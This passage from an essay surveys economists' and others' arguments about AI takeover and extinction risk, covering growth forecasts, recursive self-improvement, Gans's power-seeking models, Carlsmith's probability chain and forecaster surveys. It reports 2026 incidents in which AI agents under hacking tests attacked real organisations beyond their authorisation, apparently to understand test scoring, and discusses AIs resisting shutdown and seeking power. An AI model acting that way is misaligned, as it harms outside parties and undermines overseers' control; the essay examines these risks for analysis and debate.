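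Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. He multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI would affect within ten years by the average cost saving on that work. For example, savings of 14% on 5% of all work raise productivity by 0.7%, or 0.07 points a year over a decade. This method suits a tool that makes existing work cheaper. It leaves out AI that speeds up invention, which is the mechanism behind the predicted growth explosion, so the low estimate is not evidence against that mechanism.

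The method's results also depend heavily on its inputs. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replaced some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and got 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his estimate. Early evidence from firms doesn't settle the disagreement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, who on average expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. That is nearly 0.5 points a year, closer to Aghion and Bunel's estimate than to Acemoglu's, but nine in ten of the executives reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment over the past three years.

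### AI that speeds up AI research

An intelligence explosion could begin in one industry, long before AI has automated the rest of the economy. Thorstad directs his main criticism at this claim, which he separates from economists' questions about growth. He grants that machines may reach human-level intelligence, but rejects the assumption that they would then improve themselves at an accelerating rate for long enough to become far more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

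Thorstad thinks such claims need much stronger evidence than anyone has offered. Curves of this shape have misled people before. A 1960 model of world population, fitted to accelerating growth, reached infinity in 2026. Bottlenecks also limit computer programs. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work but not the rest, it can never run more than ten times faster. Extra hardware also seems to bring smaller and smaller gains in intelligence. As Riley Harris notes in a summary of the paper, the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but nobody would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

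The hardware argument is incomplete because developers also improve AI by finding better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. In their September 2026 paper, they try to measure what Thorstad says is missing. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power.

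They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one scale. They estimate that a 1% rise in research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient, which adds about 0.065 points to the index. The loop sustains itself only if each extra point raises research effort by at least about 15.4%, which is enough to add another point (15.4 × 0.065 ≈ 1).

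They have almost no direct evidence on that last quantity, so they work it out from what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Over roughly the same period, the gain staff reported from using Claude went from about nothing to a fourfold increase, or 9% per point. At that rate, each point leads to about 0.6 of another, which leads to about 0.35 more, and the acceleration fades out.

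This calculation is rough, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and could be wrong in either direction. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, in which case the true return is even further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over more than a year in which the effect was growing. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent return would be about 17% per point, above the threshold. The threshold itself depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues assume a threefold yearly gain but also list an estimate of tenfold, which would lower the threshold in their formula to about 7%. A rapid rise in research effort would push it back up. The paper makes a good case that nobody yet knows whether the loop sustains itself, but a weaker case that it doesn't.

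The companies' own measurements all point to a growing contribution from AI, but they come from firms with something to sell. Cunningham and colleagues collect several:

- Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- Anthropic also reports that in April 2026 its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for models released in 2025.
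- OpenAI reports that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for its own coding grew a hundredfold in six months.

Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and a hundredfold rise in a share means it started below 1%. In a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, technical workers put their productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, but this estimate is also self-reported. A METR trial in early 2025 measured experienced programmers directly and found that AI slowed them down, although the tools have improved a great deal since.

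The loop could also run into bottlenecks. AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and by one estimate, 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research compute went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. If extra researchers can't substitute for experiments, a million more AI researchers would mostly wait for chips. Some algorithmic advances also help only in larger training runs, so progress could stall if computing power stopped growing. Politics could stop that growth, since local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. AI may also be good at only some of the research. If a piece of software already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, no AI can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth to come in spurts, as AI quickly exhausts the improvements it is good at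 finding.

They also describe an acceleration that never reaches the wider economy. AI could become very good at tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as programming, mathematics and parts of AI research, while remaining mediocre at messier work. Aghion and colleagues similarly argued in 2019 that output might not explode even if machine intelligence did, as long as physical tasks remained essential and AI could not speed them up.

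### Does slow growth mean low risk?

Economists' scepticism about explosive growth doesn't show that AI will be safe, because a system can do harm without raising GDP. A model that finds software flaws faster than anyone can repair them, or that can help someone build a biological weapon, might add almost nothing to measured output. If Cunningham and colleagues are right that narrow abilities are more likely to take off first, AI could gain dangerous skills while economic growth still looks normal.

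Jones argues that bottlenecks, or weak links, delay AI's benefits but could bring its dangers forward, because damage to one link can disable the whole chain. He gives the example of someone using a superhuman programming system to hack a bank network or a virology lab. In the formula from the bottleneck example, making X₁ infinite raises output by only 100%, while cutting X₁ by 90% lowers output by 82%.

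Slow growth can even result from AI being dangerous. Erdil and Besiroglu list unreliable or misaligned AI among the things that might hold growth back, since firms may refuse to deploy systems they can't trust. An economist who saw only modest growth figures could not tell whether AI was dangerous or harmless but disappointing.

Still, if the growth sceptics are right, some routes to catastrophe are less likely. If an intelligence explosion takes decades or fades out, an AI system is unlikely to go from harmless to unstoppable before anyone can respond, and people get more chances to notice and correct failures. Bottlenecks would also delay the automation an AI would need to take power by running most of the world's factories or by giving one country an overwhelming economic lead. Some bottlenecks hinder attackers too, since someone who has designed a pathogen must still produce it. Harris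 therefore suggests that doubts about the singularity should lower concern about AI catastrophe, at least to the extent that this concern rests on the arguments of Bostrom and others for sudden self-improvement.

The inference also fails in the other direction. A reader commenting on Harris's summary points out that tenfold growth would not by itself create a significant chance of extinction. AI that could do most human jobs might still be unable to overpower humanity, so the claim that it could needs a separate argument.

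Critics who treat the two questions as one can dismiss too much. In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) discusses *AI 2040*, the sequel to a well-known scenario in which a race between the United States and China ends with either a superintelligence killing everyone with a bioweapon or a small committee controlling the superintelligence. He thinks the sequel's economic argument is poor even for someone who accepts the technology, and suggests that readers can reasonably treat a whole scenario as absurd if one of its premises is "plainly absurd". That is a fair way to judge a forecast of the whole economy but a bad way to judge the bioweapon threat, because releasing a bioweapon does not require fast growth.

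## Would a superintelligent AI behave as the argument assumes?

Even an AI that could overpower humanity would be a threat only if something led it to try. Longtermists argue that almost any goal would be enough, even without malice, because a rational agent needs resources to achieve anything. Several economists, whose field has long studied how rational agents use scarce resources, think this argument is incomplete.

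### How a harmless goal could lead to a takeover

Bostrom's paperclip AI gathers resources and resists being switched off only because doing so helps it make paperclips. The same steps would help an AI trying to cure cancer just as much. AI researchers call such steps instrumental goals. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would develop drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. Naudé sets out this reasoning before criticising it, and adds that agents who don't maximise expected utility can be exploited, so competition should eventually eliminate them.

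Giving an AI a modest goal might not limit the resources it uses. Bostrom argues that an AI asked to make exactly one million paperclips would keep using resources to recount them, because it could never be certain it had counted correctly. His argument holds only if the AI puts no value on leaving resources unused. If it put even a small value on that, it would stop recounting once a miscount was unlikely enough, as a human bookkeeper does.

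Another proposal is to make the AI unsure of what its user wants. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2017 that such an AI may let the user keep an off switch, because the user sometimes knows something it doesn't. The economist Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, objects that this works only if the AI already shares the user's interests, which is what's in doubt. Economists call the general difficulty the principal–agent problem, in which an employer has to get work out of someone with different aims. Gans concedes that economists' usual remedies for it are imperfect and can't rule out large-scale harm.

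### Does AI stay inside small worlds?

Naudé objects that developers build AI to maximise expected utility, a method that works only in what the statistician Leonard Savage called "small worlds". These are situations, such as chess, where you can list the possible outcomes beforehand and give each a probability. You can't do that in a "large world", such as a war, where you have to make some decisions as events unfold. Writing in 2022, Naudé counted chatbots and search engines as small worlds. He concluded that AI systems were very smart agents in very simple situations, and that any conflict between their goals and ours was an ordinary safety problem.

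But Savage's distinction concerns where a theory of choice is a good guide, and people act in large worlds every day without a theory that fits. An AI that used a small-world method in a large world would misjudge things and be unreliable, but it could still act there. Naudé also grants that aligning AI with human interests would become a real problem if today's methods scaled up to general intelligence, so his dispute with Bostrom is mostly about whether they will.

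The general-purpose agents of 2025 and 2026 fit Naudé's description poorly. An agent repairing software opens files, runs the program, reads the error message and changes its plan. Nobody listed the possible outcomes in advance. Its training is closer to a small world, because developers can most easily reward tasks that a computer can check, so some of the narrowness he described probably remains. If these agents don't maximise a fixed utility function, Bostrom's argument is also somewhat weaker, because an agent without one fixed goal has less reason to pursue anything to an extreme.

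In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability attacked a real company, the AI platform Hugging Face. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. A test is about as close to a small world as a developer can build, and these agents acted outside it. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored.

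This is good evidence for one part of the paperclip argument. Agents with a narrow task took harmful steps that nobody had authorised, apparently because those steps helped with the task. It is much weaker evidence that AI would cause extinction. The developers were testing these agents on hacking, so the hacking is less surprising. Breaking into a company's computers is also very far from taking the resources humanity lives on, and wanting a good test score is not a lasting plan to gain power.

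### An AI with its own control problem

Gans assumes a superintelligent AI with a single goal and asks whether it would choose to become powerful. Ordinary market models can't be used to answer this because everyone in them trades voluntarily, so he uses Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's "jungle" model, in which the strong take from the weak.

People in the jungle differ in strength, s, which runs from 0 to 1, and f(s) is what a person of strength s owns. If the AI raises its own strength to y, it can take everything that weaker people own, but reaching that strength costs it c(y). It is left with

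∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y).

It keeps gaining strength for as long as the next person's possessions are worth more than the extra power costs, or f(y) > c′(y).

Suppose everyone owns the same amount, the total is 1, and c(y) is the cost of enough power to take a share y of that total. If c(y) = y²/4, the AI takes everything and has 0.75 left after its costs. If power costs four times as much, so that c(y) = y², the AI takes only half and leaves the stronger half of humanity alone. So even in a world without law, whether the AI takes everything depends on how much power costs.

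Gans then asks how a paperclip AI would gain power. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other, specialised AIs, and that gaining power takes an AI built for that purpose. Such an AI would be stronger than its maker and would take every resource it could to become stronger still, including the metal its maker needs for paperclips. The paperclip AI would therefore not switch it on, because it can make some paperclips without this rival and none with it. It would still build AIs to do research, because it can withhold resources from them, and they would avoid building a power-seeking AI for the same reason the paperclip AI does. All these AIs would then have to trade for what they need, and Gans concludes that a paperclip AI can't make people worse off.

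The maker might try to write better instructions, such as telling the power-seeking AI to hand over the metal and then stop. Gans doubts that this would work, because the AI could never be sure that its maker no longer needed it and would keep gathering power just in case.

Gans himself identifies the most serious weakness in his argument, which is that a takeover becomes possible again if an AI can improve itself directly while keeping its old goal, because it then faces no rival. He says his paper can't determine which kind of AI people will build. A year later, Gans (2018) suggested in *AI and the paperclip problem* that the greater risk was a person who deliberately builds an AI to gain power.

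Readers on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, found two more weaknesses in a thread with the same title, *AI and the paperclip problem*. One reader argued that an AI could copy its goal into a successor far more easily than people can turn their values into code. Another answered that the goal may not be a separate piece of code that the AI can extract and reuse. Today's neural networks support the second reader's point, since nobody can identify the part that holds the goal, but anyone with access to such a network can copy all of it.

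The first reader also pointed out that the AI might gamble. Suppose it can safely make 10⁹ paperclips, or 10³⁰ if it builds a stronger AI that turns out to be loyal. If it values every paperclip equally, a one-in-a-trillion chance of loyalty makes the gamble worth an expected 10¹⁸ paperclips, a billion times the safe option. Gans avoids this result only because he assumes that the stronger AI would give the original AI nothing.

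The jungle model also rules out coalitions, an assumption that looks doubtful after July 2026, when hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. An AI may be able to gain power by working with copies of itself, without building anything stronger. Coalitions could also help people, because the weak could band together against the AI.

In a later paper, *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, Gans (2025) assumes the risks are real and asks whether public-spirited funders could contain them by backing a developer that sells only safe products. He concludes that they could not minimise the harm from unrestricted products that profit-seeking firms might release. If he is right, relying on either the AI's restraint or one developer's good intentions would be unwise.

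### Can one system pull far ahead?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that any single AI would get far enough ahead of the others to take over. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that this would require an advance that arrives in one big jump, improves abilities of all kinds and stays secret inside one project for a long time, and that each of these is rare. If each had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in 1,000. He adds that the system would have to become an agent and develop radically different values without its owners noticing, even though they would be testing and monitoring a very profitable product. It would also have to solve enormous internal coordination problems like those that slow down large firms.

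Hanson bases much of his argument on economic history. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to him, quotes him as saying that economic growth has been relatively steady because innovations are "typically tiny compared to the world economy". If past trends continue, he still expects a transition within the next few centuries that lasts about a decade, after which the world economy may double every few months instead of every 15 years. The change he calls gradual could therefore be extremely fast, provided that many firms advance together.

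Hanson's three rare conditions may not be independent. A commenter on *What are reasonable AI fears?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that links to his essay, notes that an AI able to improve itself could bring sudden progress and broad abilities at once. If the two always came together, the chance of all three conditions occurring would rise from one in 1,000 to one in 100. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that self-improvement fades out, which supports Hanson on this point. But people could still be in danger if most of the world's AI systems were indifferent to human welfare, even if none of them dominated the rest.

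The incidents of 2026 bear on Hanson's claim that owners would notice. OpenAI says it took until four days after Hugging Face made the attack public to find that its own agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic's disclosure at the end of July covered tests that went back to April. Owners who test their systems heavily can therefore miss serious misbehaviour for days or months. But both companies found it while the damage was limited and paused some of their work, which fits Hanson's view that failures will come with warnings.

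Hanson also concluded, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* in 2019, that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more later and the resources had other uses. That was reasonable advice if the problem was going to develop slowly and visibly, but it is weaker now that researchers have real failures to study.

### Intelligence and survival

Another objection is that the threat from an AI depends on its ability to survive and reproduce rather than on its intelligence. Bacteria survive in extreme environments without understanding any chemistry, because evolution selects for this ability. An AI in a data centre doesn't have it. People supply its electricity, replace its broken parts and mine its metals, and if they stopped, it would soon stop running. Some critics conclude that an AI that can't maintain and reproduce itself poses no existential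 risk.

This dependence is a real obstacle to a takeover and would give even a hostile AI a reason to keep people working, but it doesn't eliminate the risk. An AI could help release a pathogen that killed everyone and then break down itself. It could also control people while depending on them, as kings depended on farmers. A self-reproducing machine is also possible in principle. In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes observes that a cyanobacterium is a tiny factory that can copy itself in a day, using sunlight and common materials. Nobody knows how to build an industrial equivalent, so the objection that AI depends on people is stronger against a sudden takeover in the next few years than against one later in the century.

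### Would AI trade with people or take from them?

The economic theory of comparative advantage supports a more hopeful view. Suppose that in an hour an AI-controlled robot can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals, while a person can write one report or cook two meals. The robot is better at both, but in the time it takes to cook one meal it could write five reports, while the person could write only half a report. If they swap one meal for one report, the robot gives up one report for a meal instead of five, and the person gives up one meal for a report instead of two. Both gain, so superior ability alone gives the robot no reason to stop trading with people.

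The theory does not predict how well people would live. The robot could cook in six minutes the two meals that take the person an hour, so nobody will pay more for the person's hour than for six minutes of the robot's time. If the robot costs $1 an hour to run, the person earns at most 10 cents an hour. Wages can be higher when robots are scarce, because their time is then expensive. Once firms can build as many robots as they like, competition pushes the price of a robot's hour down towards the cost of its parts and power, which lowers the limit on wages. The robots also need land and energy, which could make food more expensive. People would still be better off trading than refusing to trade, but they could be much poorer than before the robots arrived, or unable to feed themselves. One commenter on Byrnes's post compares people to horses after the arrival of the car.

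People who own land or shares in AI companies could live well even if wages collapsed, as long as the AI systems respected their property. Comparative advantage can't show that AI systems would do this, because it assumes that property is secure. Byrnes makes this his most important complaint about economics. He argues that textbooks prove only that a group gains more from trade than from isolation, when it can sometimes gain even more by killing people and taking what they own. He cites colonialism and slavery as examples.

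A purely selfish agent compares what it would gain from trade with what it could take by force, minus the resources it would use up in taking it. A stronger AI would use up fewer resources. As the AI gets more productive, human work also becomes less valuable to it, while human land and energy remain useful. Trade therefore protects people least when the gap in ability is greatest, which is the case Bostrom worries about. Gans reaches his more hopeful conclusion because the AIs in his model choose to stay powerless and so have to trade. He also suggests that AIs may uphold property rights because these rights protect them too, but they might not extend those rights to people.

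Another reader of Byrnes's post thinks no takeover would be needed. An AI economy could grow, with almost nobody opposing it, until humanity was a "tiny little ignorable thing in the corner". People's survival would then depend on how the systems running everything else treated them.

### Tool, capital or new kind of agent?

Byrnes thinks economists overlook these possibilities because of the terms they learn. Textbooks divide the inputs to production into labour, which means people, and capital, which includes machines. In his view, economists therefore class AI as capital, like an injection-moulding machine, and don't worry about its motives. Byrnes has in mind an AI that could found and run a company, do research and pick up new skills as an ambitious adult does. He admits that no such system exists yet, but expects one in his lifetime and thinks it would be more like labour than capital.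 He also complains that economists use GDP to judge how much the world is changing and overlook the feedback loop of AI building more AI.

Some economists agree with him. A professor who cites Growiec's 2022 book as his own says colleagues usually assume, without saying so, that AI will always be a tool in people's hands. He prefers to divide production into physical work and information processing, whether people or machines do them. Another economist says economists understand AI's possible consequences less well than randomly chosen people do.

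Others think Byrnes has misread the disagreement. One commenter argues that economists leave out AI that stages coups or starts businesses because they don't expect it to have the ability or inclination, and that a market can balance supply and demand at any given moment while it grows. The commenter also notes that the economist Tyler Cowen has described AI as partly labour, partly capital and partly a gain in productivity. Another commenter says most economists, like most other academics, doubt that superintelligence will arrive in the next decade or so. Byrnes replies that the ten-year timeline can't be the real issue, because people plan for the climate of 2100 and anyone who sincerely expected superintelligence within 50 years would treat it as a central fact about the future. He is criticising economists who have never considered such AI, not those who have considered it and judge it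 unlikely, and he concedes that he may be wrong about what they are thinking.

The survey by Karger and colleagues partly tests Byrnes's claim about training. Economists expected less growth from rapid AI progress than any other group, as Byrnes would predict, but the AI experts and the general public were also far from expecting explosive growth. The test is limited because the survey described what AI could do but didn't mention AI having aims of its own.

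His description of the field is also less accurate than it was. In 2017, Gans modelled AI as an agent with its own goal, and the recent theory papers on AI that may not share its user's aims do the same.

Perhaps the most useful challenge comes from a commenter who asks why an AI would spend money according to its own preferences. If it spends as its owners wish, its profits and losses are theirs, and ordinary economics can describe the result. Byrnes answers that an AI could pursue ambitious projects, as Jeff Bezos did when he used his Amazon money to build rockets, and that a badly aligned AI might choose projects nobody wants. The agents of July 2026 departed from their developers' wishes, but they did so while working on a task that people had given them. Economists already have models for a worker who cuts corners on an assignment, but they would need different ones for an AI that kept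 its own aims across tasks and could build up wealth to pursue them.

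## Can the date and the danger of superintelligence be forecast?

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that anyone can say how likely an AI catastrophe is. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) points out that nobody at the start of the printing press or of fossil fuels had much idea of what would follow. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific story about the distant future, including extinction, as unlikely. He also thinks that people become too pessimistic the longer they reason about the future, because it is easier to describe how everything ends than how a changed society would function.

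Cowen's second complaint is about the pessimists' method. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a 2023 forum post, quotes his remarks on the podcast EconTalk that year. He said he had asked well-informed people for a mathematical model of how AI would end the world and, after some 20 years of discussion, had not found one. COVID and climate change have many models, and anyone can inspect their assumptions and test them against data. In a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives republished, he adds that the pessimists want to stop a major technology without a large body of peer-reviewed research to support them. He demands strong evidence partly because he thinks they are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state, according to the episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023).

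The demand for models is fair, but climate economics is a questionable standard. Nordhaus's damage formula passed peer review even though it did not allow for a sudden collapse, the outcome that matters most here. Cowen also makes long-range forecasts. He expects AI's benefits to considerably outweigh its harms, and thinks AI is more likely to lower total existential risk than to raise it, because better science would help against other dangers. If nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology, his forecasts are no better supported than the pessimists'.

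### Uncertainty is not evidence of safety

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that it is a fallacy to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, things will be fine. In his example, if astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth, people would not be reassured by their inability to predict what it would do.

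Alexander looks for a stronger version of Cowen's argument and rejects three candidates, one of which relies on base rates. Humanity has survived perhaps a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander also counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%. His account of prehistory is rough, but he is right that choosing one comparison over the other requires an argument.

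Another version divides the probability equally among scenarios. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders, and if we can list 100 possibilities, extinction seems to get only 1%. This fails because anyone can lower that figure by splitting a harmless scenario in two. The last version sets the probability at zero until someone proves otherwise. Alexander compares this with early claims that there was "no evidence" of the new coronavirus spreading between people, when nobody had studied the question.

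Alexander is less convincing when he says that we should give 50% to a statement about which we know nothing. That figure also depends on how we divide the possibilities. Extinction gets one half if the options are "AI kills everyone" and "it doesn't", but one third if they are "AI kills everyone", "AI rules everyone" and "AI does neither". His own estimate is 33%, which he says comes from long thought, but he doesn't show how he reached it. His argument is a good reply to anyone who finds ignorance reassuring, but it doesn't support an estimate of 33% over one of 3%.

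### Multiplying the steps

One reader of the 2023 post answered Cowen's challenge by pointing to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), in which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith breaks the argument into six steps. Carlsmith estimates the probability of each step assuming that the earlier ones have happened.

1. By 2070, people can affordably build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its own situation: 65%.
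2. They have strong incentives to do so: 80%.
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive systems that do: 40%.
4. Some systems in use seek power in very harmful ways: 65%.
5. This grows until humanity permanently loses control: 40%.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith calls his numbers subjective and unstable, and he later raised the total to more than 10%.

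Because the probabilities are multiplied, a small change in each one can greatly change the result. Lowering every probability by ten percentage points gives 1.6%, while raising each by ten points, with the last capped at 100%, gives 12.7%, about eight times as much. The number of steps, which is chosen by whoever constructs the argument, also matters, because people rarely give any step a probability close to 100%. Four steps at 80% give 41%, while ten give 11%. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides much the same argument differently, with a separate claim that some AI systems will know they are AI systems.

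A long chain is misleading if its author forgets that the steps share causes. Suppose you think there is an even chance that AI is hard to control. If it is hard, each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance on its own, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the true figure is

½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ = 36.5%,

nearly three times as high. Once the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the second step should get 82% and the third 89%. Carlsmith's method allows for this, but only if he raised the later numbers enough, and it is difficult to do that by intuition. Hanson's three rare conditions for a takeover raise the same problem.

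A chain also covers only one route to disaster, so it can understate the total risk. Three independent routes with a 5% chance each would together give a 14% chance of disaster. Carlsmith adds only a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit his premises, and his total excludes catastrophes that people deliberately cause with AI. But a chain that leaves out a chance for people to notice the danger and stop it will overstate the risk.

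Carlsmith's chain meets the first half of Cowen's demand, because critics can see and dispute each assumption. Economists have since built their own models. For example, Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, organise and evaluate scenarios ranging from extinction to an end of scarcity. The second half of the demand, a test against data, is much harder to meet. Another reader of the post built a simulation in which AI systems become better aligned until their skill at deception overtakes human oversight. The reader says Cowen agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence.

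### What forecasters expect

Without such data, the best estimates come from people who have thought about the question or have a good forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed superforecasters, members of the public and the institute's expert panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people today, within five years. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would directly cause one if AI progress by 2030 were slow, and if it were rapid. The scenarios were much like those in the March 2026 survey of economists. The table gives the experts' medians.

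| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The overall risk depends on how likely rapid progress is, and the economists in the March survey gave it only a 14% chance. If the risk under moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, their probabilities for the three scenarios imply a roughly 3% to 7% chance of catastrophe by 2100. This estimate mixes two groups of people and treats medians as averages, so it is reliable only as an order of magnitude.

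The experts also put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of that danger to AI, compared with roughly 30% of the danger if progress is slow. Respondents who expected less danger often thought smaller disasters would lead governments to act before anything killed so many people.

Experts and superforecasters think smaller disasters are likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Respondents most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure.

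None of these figures is an estimate of existential risk as longtermists define it. Humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its people, so some of the catastrophes in the table would not be existential. The figures also exclude an AI taking permanent control without killing many people, which longtermists would consider existential.

Older surveys show how much the wording of a question can matter. The machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, but 10% when asked whether people's inability to control AI would cause it. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Only 17% of the researchers invited replied, and those worried about AI may have been more willing to. Wording can affect the public's answers even more. In one of the institute's early studies,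 the public's median estimate of existential risk fell from 5% to one in 15 million when the question was phrased differently.

Forecasters have continued to disagree after long discussion. Hadshar describes a 2022 tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated existential risks from June to October, and the two groups still disagreed widely at the end. In the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks on the question in 2023. The worried group's median chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, more than 150 times the sceptics' 0.12%. The organisers had picked participants who disagreed, so the result doesn't show how divided experts are in general, but it does show that careful people can study the same evidence for weeks and still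 disagree this much.

### Arrival dates

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are hard to compare because they define it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the expert panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median forecast date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

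These dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. If we include that possibility, the experts' figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, give a much earlier date. In July 2026 their median for the first general AI system was October 2032. To count, a single system must pass a hard version of the Turing test, do well on tests of knowledge and control a robot. A system could meet these criteria before AI can outperform good lawyers or managers at their jobs. The panel's definition of AGI doesn't require any skill at robotics, and neither definition requires superintelligence.

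The AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, pays particular attention to an earlier milestone, when AI can take over the programming work of an AI company. In the scenario, this happens in early 2027 and superintelligence follows before the end of the year. *AI 2027* presents this as a plausible path, not a median forecast. The early date also depends on the claim that AI would rapidly speed up its own development, and a rough estimate by Cunningham and colleagues does not support that claim.

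The most widely used measure of progress comes from METR, which times skilled people on software tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026). In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, though a correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. Several later estimates, including one from the AI Futures Project, put the doubling time at about four months.

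METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its present tests. A 50% success rate is also a low standard for work that nobody checks. At an 80% success rate, Mythos Preview's horizon was only three hours and six minutes. The tasks are all in software, so a long horizon doesn't show that AI could run a hospital or win a negotiation.

Even so, the measurements give some reason to think the expert panel is too cautious. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected the best 80% horizon at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours, and Mythos Preview had almost reached that by 8 May. Experts expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, and superforecasters expected this in 2028. If the horizon doubles every four to seven months, it will reach eight hours within about ten months of May's result. A panel that underestimates progress in programming may also have put AGI too late, but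 programming is one of the areas where AI improves fastest.

### Can interest rates reveal what investors expect?

Unlike survey respondents, investors lose money when they are wrong. Cowen used this point against the pessimists in his Bloomberg column. He noted that markets looked calm and that most pessimists had not changed their investments, though they could profit by betting on a fall in share prices before the catastrophe. This is weak evidence about small risks, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% this century has no reason to expect a crash next year, and nobody could collect on a bet after extinction.

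Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed a better test in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will mean little to them later. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save either. In both cases borrowers must offer more to attract savings, so real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, should rise. Adding a yearly extinction risk x to the Ramsey rule gives

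r = δ + x + γg.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), the paper that grew out of the post, sets δ at 1% and γ at 1. With no risk of extinction, the real rate is then 2% if consumption grows by 1% a year, and 31% if AI raises growth to 30%. Real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote the post, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly wrong.

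The test depends on a link between growth and interest rates that earlier studies had found to be weak or negative. Chow and colleagues argue that those studies mismeasured real rates because they estimated expected inflation from past inflation. Chow and colleagues instead use bonds whose payments rise with inflation, which show the real rate directly. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates over 10 to 20 years tended to come before faster growth. Forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries showed the same pattern. But inflation-linked bonds have existed for only a few decades, so the 20-year periods overlap heavily, and nothing in the data resembles growth of 30%.

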